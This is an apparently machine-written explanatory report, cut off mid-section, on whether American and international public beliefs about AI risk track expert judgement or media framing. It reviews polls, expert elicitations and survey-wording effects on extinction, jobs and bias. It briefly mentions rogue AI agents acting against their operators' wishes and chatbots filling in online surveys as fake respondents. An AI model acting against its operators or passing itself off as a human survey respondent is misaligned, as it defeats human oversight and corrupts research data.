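# Does Public Understanding of AI Risk Track Expert Disagreement or Media Framing?

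## What would it mean for public opinion to follow experts or the media?

Public understanding of AI risk is what people outside the field believe about the harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do, including how likely they think it is and how much it worries them. The harms fall into two broad groups. Immediate harms come from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Polling organisations ask the public about both. Other researchers ask specialists similar questions, and the specialists disagree widely about existential risk in particular. Communication scholars study how journalists present the subject.

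The question is whether people's beliefs about AI come from the views of experts or from what news coverage emphasizes. "Follow" is meant causally here, so public opinion follows experts only if it would have been different had the experts thought differently. "Track" is a weaker term, meaning only that public opinion matches expert opinion, whether or not one influences the other.

### Four senses of tracking

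The simplest comparison is whether the typical member of the public gives a catastrophe about the same probability as the typical expert, or expects it to be about as bad. The result depends heavily on whether "typical" means the median or the mean. If nine experts answer 1% and a tenth answers 50%, their median is 1% and their mean is 5.9%. A public median of 6% would then be almost equal to the experts' mean but six times their median.

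The public could also rank risks in the same order as experts but disagree with them about how likely each one is. Suppose experts put the chance of serious harm at 40% for misinformation, 20% for job losses and 2% for loss of control, and the public answers 80%, 40% and 4%. The public's estimates are all twice as high, but the order is the same. Researchers measure this kind of agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for the same order. A government needs the ranking to decide which risk to deal with first, but the levels matter more for deciding how much to spend in total.

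Spread is harder to interpret. Where experts disagree, one might expect a well-informed public to be unsure. But public answers can vary widely either because each person is hesitant or because half the population is certain of one thing and half is certain of the opposite. In the latter case, the spread might look just like the experts' own, even though nobody in the public has noticed that experts disagree. A proper test therefore has to ask people how confident they are, or what they believe experts think.

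Finally, public belief could track changes in expert belief over time. A public that is always twice as worried as the experts would still track them in this sense, because its worry would rise and fall with theirs. Detecting this requires asking comparable samples of both groups the same question repeatedly over several years.

All four comparisons require the two groups to answer the same kind of question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, notes that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although they mean different things. A perception is an interpretation of what AI does in society, while an attitude is an evaluation of it. An expert's probability of extinction and a citizen's level of concern also measure different things, since someone may think a disaster unlikely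 and still worry about it a great deal.

### Agenda-setting, framing and persuasion

Media influence could work through at least three mechanisms, and they leave different traces.

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw (1972) argued in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a news story and from its position. They interviewed undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that the voters ranked the main issues in nearly the same order as the news did by emphasis. In a later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs lists cues that readers pick up, such as the lead story on page one, the size of headlines and the opening item of a broadcast.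 He also reports that the strength of the match varies widely by place, with correlations from +0.39 in Machida City, Japan, to +0.90 in Pamplona, Spain. These findings are about how important people think an issue is, so a person who starts to count AI among the country's main problems after a month of headlines may not have changed their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Framing concerns how a text presents a subject once it is on the agenda. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, or more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a text need not do all four. If a company uses AI to sort job applications, one article might define the problem as discrimination, trace it to biased training data, call it unjust and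 recommend audits. Another might present the same software as an early step in handing decisions to machines that nobody fully controls, and recommend limits on how capable such machines may become. Both articles could contain only true statements and still frame the software differently, partly through what each leaves out.

Researchers call this emphasis framing, which means stressing some aspects of a subject so that the audience gives them more weight. Entman gives the example of a survey question about AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A well-known experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Entman also describes, tested a different kind of framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. When they described a programme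 against a disease threatening 600 people as saving 200 for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22% did.

Persuasion by argument changes what people believe to be true. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997), in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, separate framing from theories of persuasion on this ground, since those theories centre on belief change. A simple formula common in psychology makes the difference clear. It treats a person's attitude A towards something as a weighted sum of considerations:

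A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the person believes the thing to be in one respect, and each w is the weight they give that respect. Suppose someone believes that a law to slow AI development would prevent accidents (v₁ = +4) and hurt the economy (v₂ = −3). With equal weights of 0.5, A is +0.5 and the person mildly favours the law. An article that dwells on the economy may shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers A to −0.9. The person now opposes the law, although their beliefs about it haven't changed. An argument that the law would prevent hardly any accidents might instead lower v₁ to +1, which with the old weights gives A = −1.0. Because the two routes lead to nearly the same attitude, researchers cannot distinguish them using a poll that records only support or opposition, and have to measure the beliefs separately.

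Real articles usually mix the mechanisms, because a story that stresses a danger also tends to supply facts about it. A frame in a text also may not affect readers. Entman points out that salience depends on the ideas people already hold, so one reader may notice a single obscure mention while another misses a repeated theme.

### What the instruments can show

Pollsters recruit **probability-based samples** at random from a list that covers most of the population, typically residential addresses. People join opt-in samples through advertisements, reward sites or their own enrolment. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared three samples of each type, with nearly 30,000 US adults in all, against 28 benchmarks from official data. The probability-based panels differed from the benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points on average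 and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who say yes to almost anything. In those samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1–2% on the probability-based panels. This is a particular problem for questions about unusual beliefs, where a few per cent of careless answers can look like a real minority.

Randomly recruited survey panels can still be biased. Pew's three probability-based panels all overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that politically engaged people are more willing to take part. Brick and Bailey (2024) explain in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* that when few of the people contacted respond, a random contact list no longer yields a random sample, although it still limits bias better than the alternatives. People with strong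 feelings about technology may answer AI surveys more readily than others of the same age and education, and weighting on those two traits would not correct for that.

A newer worry is that chatbots are filling in the questionnaires. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably machine-written, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The survey company Prolific funded the work and built the detector, which outside researchers have not been able to check.

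A good sample shows what a population answers at a given moment. It cannot show why.

**Expert elicitation** is a structured survey of specialists' judgements, often expressed as probabilities. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends the method for cases where policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Elicitation can also reveal disagreement. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, observes that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents suggest. The participants in that study complained that they could mark very low confidence on the questionnaire but not "I don't know". The format of an elicitation can therefore also produce opinions that the experts don't hold.

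For AI, the main problems with expert surveys are that respondents may be unrepresentative and their predictions are hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that experts cannot yet have a track record of predicting AI that matches human ability across the board. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 AI risk specialists, notes that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Both biases could be present at once, since a researcher can expect rapid progress and also fear it.

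It is hard to correct for experts who refuse to answer a survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the reposted account of a survey from the early 2010s, quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The researchers picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Those three did not expect human-level machines later than the average respondent, but their answers are weak evidence about the 25 who still declined. An expert elicitation therefore shows what a particular group judged under a particular procedure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that where expert groups diverge, the human baseline is itself uncertain. The public may then track one group while departing from another.

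**Superforecasters** are people who have forecast accurately in past tournaments, and they are not necessarily specialists. Their record is evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has been able to test whether that skill carries over to an event that may be decades off or that has never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* chose specialists because telling 24 kinds of AI risk apart takes knowledge that generalists lack, accepting that their probabilities might be less accurate than those of forecasters.

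In **randomised survey experiments**, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text, so the difference between their average answers estimates the text's effect. This is the most direct way to learn whether a message can change a belief, but it doesn't show how many people see such a message in ordinary life, whether they would choose to read it, or how long the change lasts once they see rival messages. Experiments are also fairly scarce. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments.

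### The rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the public learns roughly what experts think and adjusts its views to match. A second is that public opinion mainly follows media emphasis. Many scholars of AI hold some version of the second. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 such scholars in the summer of 2020. The interviewees felt that news media, science fiction and technology companies present AI as either a menace or a cure-all, which distracts the public from what the technology can actually do. The study did not measure public opinion, so it does not test the hypothesis.

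Public opinion may also follow political leaders. Entman summarises the political scientist John Zaller's view that political elites control how issues are framed, to the point that a different frame can produce a different "public opinion" in the polls. On this account, journalists mostly pass on politicians' emphasis.

The remaining hypothesis is that people judge AI from their own experience and prior values. Biały and colleagues find that support tends to be higher where AI seems to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and lower where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. They also report that trust in an institution can substitute for trust in the AI it uses. Someone who distrusts the police may therefore distrust police software without any influence from the media.

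| Public belief follows | Pattern in polls | Pattern over time | Pattern in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | The public ranks risks as experts do; people who know expert views sit closest to them | Belief shifts after expert views shift | Learning what experts think moves people towards it |
| Media emphasis | Heavy news users worry most about the risks with most coverage | Concern rises and fades with coverage, even without new events | A change of emphasis alters concern or priorities |
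| Political leaders | Party supporters differ, most of all those who follow politics closely | Gaps open after leaders take sides | The same message works differently depending on which leader sends it |
| Own experience and prior values | Belief varies with work, use of AI and values more than with news habits | Change is slow, except where people's own circumstances change | Messages have small or brief effects |

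The hypotheses can be true together, and the expert and media hypotheses overlap. Few people read technical papers, so expert opinion reaches most of the public through journalists. If scientists issue a warning, newspapers report it, and readers grow worried, the outcome fits both hypotheses. Cases where the two predict different opinions are more informative, such as a risk that gets heavy news coverage although most experts rate it low.

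### Why coverage and concern rise together

A correlation between the number of AI stories each month and the share of people who are concerned would not show that the media caused the concern, because real events drive both. When a company lays off staff and cites AI, reporters write about it, but the laid-off workers and their friends would know about it without the coverage.

A small model shows the size of the problem. Let E stand for events, C for coverage and P for public concern, and suppose

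C = aE + u and P = bE + cC + e

where a and b are positive, c is the true effect of coverage on concern, and u and e are chance influences unrelated to events and to each other. An analyst who knows only C and P, and fits a straight line through them, will on average find a slope of

c + ab · Var(E) / Var(C)

where Var stands for variance, the amount by which a quantity fluctuates. Even if coverage has no effect at all (c = 0), the slope is positive. The more closely coverage follows events, the larger the share of its variance that comes from E, and the harder it becomes to separate the two. Influence may also run backwards, because editors commission more stories on subjects that already worry their readers.

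Timing gives limited evidence about whether coverage causes concern. If concern rises before coverage does, coverage cannot have caused that rise, but if coverage rises first, reporters may only have heard of the event before the public did. Better evidence comes from changes in AI coverage whose causes are unrelated to AI. For example, an election may push technology news off the front pages for a month while AI development continues as before. If concern about AI then drops among people who rely on those front pages but not among others, events in AI are unlikely to explain the drop.

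## What does the public believe about catastrophe, bias and jobs?

Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Pollsters have asked much less about bias. They have also asked different questions about each risk, sometimes about what people expect and sometimes about how they feel, so a higher percentage for one risk doesn't necessarily mean that people worry about it more.

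### The overall mood

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about AI. The latest results, in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), come from 3,488 adults on a probability-based panel who answered between 22 and 28 June 2026. When asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points.

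The question shows which feeling is stronger in each person, but not how strong it is. Someone who is mildly uneasy about AI and sees no appeal in it gives the same answer as someone who is terrified.

In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022, rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, with a short definition and a reference to "artificial intelligence computer programs". That probably made little difference, because concern was only one point higher a year later, after Pew had dropped the definition.

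The overall level of concern has been flat since 2023, but who is worried has changed considerably. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell in every survey, from 59% to 47%. The general tone of news coverage does not easily explain why these two groups moved in opposite directions. But younger and older people get their news from different places, so the pattern doesn't rule out media influence.

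A single question can mislead, and Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, checked Pew's result against four other surveys from 2026. He left out opt-in polls. The five surveys were:

| Survey | Field dates in 2026 | US adults | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% positive |
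| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

In all five surveys, negative views outnumber positive ones. The ratio ranges from nearly six to one in Pew's survey to less than two to one in Quinnipiac's, partly because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Quinnipiac telephoned randomly generated numbers while the other four used online panels, so an error peculiar to online panels could not explain the agreement. All five could still over-represent people with strong feelings about technology.

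### Catastrophe

The most direct recent evidence on public concern about existential risk is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national telephone poll of adults released on 30 September. Respondents answered the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of these, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

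Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a reasonable but weak claim. The question used the words "could potentially", so respondents were reacting to a possibility. Their level of concern is not a probability, so the 73% cannot be compared with an expert's estimate that the chance is, say, 5%. The poll also followed warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that act on their own against their operators' wishes), and respondents may still have had those warnings in mind.

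Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. About half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this to mean that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse. The result shows only that more people rank misuse first, because even someone who finds both dangers terrifying had to pick one.

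Since 73% were concerned about human survival and 52% were more worried about human misuse, at least 25% of adults gave both answers (73 + 52 − 100 = 25). The survival question didn't specify how AI might threaten humanity, so these people may have been thinking of a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or a war fought with autonomous weapons. The poll therefore doesn't show that 73% of Americans fear losing control of AI.

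Fear of losing control does appear in other surveys. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes an international poll by the research company Public First, in which many respondents named scenarios where AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a US survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. However, respondents may have understood "human control" differently, since it could mean anything from preventing a takeover by machines to having a doctor check a diagnosis.

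Many people also want AI development to slow down. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A larger share, 86%, would require independent safety standards even if they delayed development. These preferences are consistent with fear of catastrophe, but someone who worried only about unemployment might give the same answers.

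### Jobs

Pew asks Americans whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share answering "not sure" fell from 16% to 14%, so the increase in pessimism seems to have come mainly from people who had expected little change or had been unsure.

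McClain and Park give results by age for this question as well, which makes it possible to compare people's expectations about jobs with their general feelings:

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
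| All adults | 51% | 52% | 64% | 71% |

General concern about AI and the expectation of job losses don't always move together. Among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by nine points while the share expecting job losses rose by three. People aged 65 and over are the most concerned overall but the least likely to expect fewer jobs, so much of their concern presumably has other causes.

Both figures rose steeply only among adults under 30. Many of them are looking for their first permanent job, so they have more reason than most to worry about who is hiring, regardless of news coverage. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026), based on a survey from 17 to 23 February, found that they were also more likely than older people to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves. Using AI hasn't reassured them. Most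 adults under 30 use chatbots, according to McClain and Park, and as many of them say chatbots hurt their creativity as say chatbots help it.

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without being worried about it. British evidence measures worry more directly. Between 16 and 22 April, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Asked about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI", 28% were very worried and 41% somewhat worried. A majority (57%) agreed most with the statement that "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment", while 17% thought it would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated and 26% didn't know. Opinium uses opt-in online panels. It weighted the answers by age, education, past votes and several other traits, but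 the results are less reliable than those from a random sample.

Fewer people expected the most extreme outcome. When asked to choose between predictions, 22% thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, 31% expected job losses without unrest, 16% thought new jobs would appear quickly enough for society to adapt, and 31% didn't know.

King's also asked about two published forecasts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and 56% thought this at least fairly likely. The other forecast, taken from a World Economic Forum report, was that AI would eliminate around 90 million jobs worldwide but create nearly twice as many, and only 25% thought that likely. Both could come true, since entry-level office jobs might disappear while other work grew, but the public found the gloomier forecast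 much easier to believe. The questions didn't attribute the forecasts to anyone, so the result is weak evidence of whether people defer to Amodei or to the Forum. Amodei has since softened his view, suggesting that jobs will change as people adapt to AI.

Senior managers were more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect on the number of jobs. In a separate sample of 506 senior managers, 49% expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminated. But 59% believed the forecast about entry-level office work, the same share as the public. Senior managers may know more about hiring plans than most people, but they also have more to gain from automation.

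Much of the public's pessimism is about the future. In the UK, 32% of people said that AI is mainly replacing workers now, while 47% said it will be in five years. People can judge the present partly from their own workplaces, but to forecast they have to rely on other things, such as what others tell them or how fast AI seems to be improving.

People are also less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* covers a Gallup International survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 36% were worried that AI could replace their own job. National figures depend heavily on how many people have a job. In Pakistan, only 13% were worried, but 52% said they did no paid work.

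### Bias

The evidence on bias is much thinner. The most useful representative figure comes from August 2024, when Pew surveyed the US public alongside AI experts. In that survey, 55% of the public were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, and 56% about job losses. There are no 2026 figures on bias equivalent to those on jobs, so it is unclear whether concern about bias has changed since.

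Pollsters have focused on issues other than discrimination. The government priorities that Labow discusses are human control, protecting workers, innovation, environmental harm and competition with other countries.

The closest current figures to a measure of public belief about AI bias concern economic inequality. In Pew's 37-country study, 46% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, which is different from believing that AI is biased. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications is biased even if the gap stays the same. Mass unemployment could also widen the gap without any system treating one group worse than another.

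The word "bias" is ambiguous in a survey. Some people will think of software that treats Black and white applicants differently, and others of a chatbot that leans to the political left or right. Both groups may say they are very concerned, so the 55% could combine two worries with different causes and remedies.

Personal experience is also a poor guide to this risk. An applicant who is turned down after a computer has scored her CV knows only that she was rejected. Detecting discrimination usually requires comparing hundreds or thousands of decisions, so most people can learn about it only from researchers, regulators or journalists. If pollsters asked about bias every year, it would be a good test of whether public belief follows expert findings or news coverage.

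### Beyond the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published on 17 September, presents Pew's results from 37 countries. The interviews outside the United States probably took place between 8 February and 13 May, the dates given for another report on Pew's 2026 international survey, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Pew Research Center, 2026). The American figures are identical to those from Pew's June survey, so they don't independently confirm it.

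In the median country, 46% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Only 9% expected more jobs, 13% expected little difference, and 25% were unsure. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia (both 76%), followed by the United States (71%). Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to add jobs than to remove them (27% against 26%). In Thailand and the Philippines, people who were unsure outnumbered those who expected fewer jobs.

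Many countries therefore share the direction of the American result, but its strength is typical only of some richer ones. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the Pew study by the Russian news agency АПН, reports a figure of 61% in both Canada and the UK and 60% in France. TechSpot suggests that people in richer countries are gloomier because they expect AI to take office jobs in particular. Uncertainty also explains part of the pattern. Within many middle-income countries, poorer and less educated people were less likely to predict job losses largely because more of them were unsure.

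People who had heard a lot about AI were more pessimistic about jobs. This pattern would appear if news coverage caused the pessimism, if coverage accurately passed on what economists think, or if people already worried about their jobs read more about AI.

General concern varies more across countries than expectations about jobs. In the median country, 37% of people were more concerned than excited and 41% were equally concerned and excited, compared with 52% and 37% in the United States. Pew Research Center had found a median of 34% more concerned across 25 countries in spring 2025, but the two medians cover different sets of countries, so the difference doesn't show that worry grew worldwide. Expecting job losses is also different from disliking AI. South Korea, for example, ties for first in expecting fewer jobs, yet 21% of South Koreans are more excited than concerned, over twice the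 American share.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), which Gallup published five days after Pew's report, finds that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. This looks very different from Pew's headline finding, but some of the conflict is only apparent, because people can be hopeful about AI in general and still expect it to reduce employment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large international surveys, finds a similar regional divide, with the greatest optimism in Southeast Asia and lower expectations in North America and Europe. Overall attitudes to AI in the United States are therefore a poor guide to attitudes in the rest of the world.

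These international results cover jobs and general feelings, so they don't show whether 73% of people elsewhere would also say they are concerned about human survival.

### How the three worries rank

The ranking of these risks depends on whether it is based on what people expect or what worries them. Job losses come first by expectation, with seven in ten Americans predicting that AI will reduce employment within 20 years. The Quinnipiac poll measured concern that future systems might threaten human survival, and nothing in it suggests that most respondents think extinction is likely.

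Public levels of worry about jobs and catastrophe are much closer. When AP-NORC asked the same people about both on the same scale, about eight in ten gave high priority both to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control. Public First's international poll also found job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors among the most common fears. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% are very concerned about survival, while 28% in the King's study are very worried about job losses. But the two surveys differ in country, sampling method and wording, so these figures don't show which worry is more common.

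Bias is the hardest of the three to rank. GZERO Media does not list it among the leading fears, which suggests that fewer people think of it unprompted. Yet when Pew asked about it directly in 2024, Americans were as concerned about it as about jobs. The most likely order is jobs first, catastrophe close behind and bias third, but bias could easily rank higher if pollsters asked about all three in the same survey.

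## How much do the answers depend on how the question is asked?

A change of wording can move the share of people who seem to fear extinction from AI by tens of percentage points. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises organisations and funders, surveyed 2,444 American adults and compared its results with those of a recent YouGov poll. Between them, the two pollsters had asked about extinction in five ways:

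| Pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI might end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | How likely is it that AI will cause extinction? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities | How likely is it within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | How likely is it within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
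| Rethink Priorities | Which of these causes of extinction is the most likely? | 4% chose AI |

Some of these gaps would appear even if every respondent answered carefully. Extinction within 10 years cannot be more likely than extinction within 50. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but less so than nuclear war, would pick nuclear war as the most likely cause, as 42% did. The figures therefore don't contradict each other, but a newspaper could report almost any of them as the share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

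### Concern is not a probability

Rethink Priorities points out that YouGov's respondents could have understood "concerned" in several ways. They might have meant that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it.

As a rough model, suppose people call themselves concerned when p × L exceeds some personal threshold, where p is the probability they give a disaster and L is how bad it would be. For extinction, L is so large that a small p is enough. A 2% chance of losing 8 billion people is 160 million expected deaths, and most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. So someone can consistently put the chance of extinction at 2% and be very concerned about it.

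A poll on concern counts the people who are above their own thresholds. Nobody can calculate p from that count without knowing L and t for each person. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but the public's median estimate could still match the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The poll result would fit a public median of 1% or 40% equally well. A lack of concern is no better a guide to p, since a person may think a catastrophe likely but expect it long after their own death.

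The concern people express in polls also differs from how much they worry day to day. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with daily worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggests that harms such as losing a job are easier to picture than extinction.

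In the same survey, older people were less inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely, yet in Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, people aged 65 and over were among the most concerned about AI in general. This is another hint that people can be concerned about AI without thinking it likely to cause extinction, but only a hint, because the questions and years differ.

### Naming a risk and recognising one

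Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In a 2023 YouGov poll, British respondents instead picked up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Unprompted (2024) | From a list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
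| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly twice as many people chose AI when they saw it on a list. The list's real effect may be even larger, because most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two causes, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' named three. That difference should have lowered all of YouGov's percentages.

The order of the top two depends partly on how researchers sort written answers. Many respondents wrote about war without mentioning nuclear weapons, and Rethink Priorities put those answers in a separate category. When it combined them with weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75%, compared with 65% for all environmental causes together.

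There are two obvious explanations for the gap on AI. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. Rethink Priorities' American survey from April 2023 included a weak test of the second explanation, asking respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. This could mean that some people conceal the belief, or just that people overestimate how many others hold it.

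An unprompted question measures something close to what agenda-setting researchers measure, so heavy media coverage could raise the 9% even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed.

### How 1%, 15% and 26% can describe the same answers

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely, as a percentage, AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% answered exactly zero.

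All of these can be true at once because the answers pile up at the bottom of the scale and thin out slowly towards the top. Suppose that 100 people answer as follows:

| Estimate | 0% | 1% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 17 | 15 |

The most common estimate is 1%, the median is 15%, and the mean is 26%. Of the 100 people, 15 answer 75%, and they account for 11 of the mean's 26 points. A headline could report either that the typical American puts the risk at 1% or that half of Americans put it at 15% or more. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution for this reason.

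The median of 15% also looks less alarming when compared with answers given in words. In April, 78% said extinction within 50 years was "not at all" or "only slightly" likely. The June question covered a longer period, but many people still seem to regard a chance of 15% or more as slight.

### When 50% means "don't know"

When surveys ask for the chance of a fairly unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking, suspiciously many people answer 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced these answers to open-ended scales, where people can give any number. Some respondents appear to use 50 to mean that they have no idea, as in "fifty-fifty". The excess disappeared when the scale listed explicit response options. Analysts who take the surplus answers literally will overestimate how likely people think a rare event is, so Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and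 colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked for a way to redistribute them.

In the hypothetical group of 100, if the 17 people who answer 50% all mean "don't know" and a researcher leaves them out, the median falls from 15% to 10% and the mean from 26% to 21%. But the researcher can't tell from the answers alone which of the 17 mean 50% and which mean "don't know".

Better response scales help people report probabilities. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) describes an experiment in which a nationally representative Dutch sample estimated the chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. Participants were randomly assigned to type a percentage, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a similar line that then displayed a magnifier. Both lines reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were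 less comfortable with numbers. In all three formats, the answers correlated with people's actual health behaviour and outcomes. The public's probabilities therefore carry information about familiar risks, but there are no outcomes against which to check their estimates for human extinction.

Grouping answers into ranges creates a different difficulty, because someone with no idea and someone with a considered estimate of 45% would both tick a box marked 40–60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, and the median answer beforehand fell in that range. The audience's answers were far above the researchers' median of 5% on a similar question, but the paper lists the ranges as only one of several likely reasons. Others include that people chose to attend and that AI had advanced considerably between the two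 surveys.

### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where experts and superforecasters estimated and debated catastrophic risks. For comparison, it put similar questions to 912 college graduates from the opt-in platform Prolific. The graduates answered in percentages, and the Institute later asked them again in a different format.

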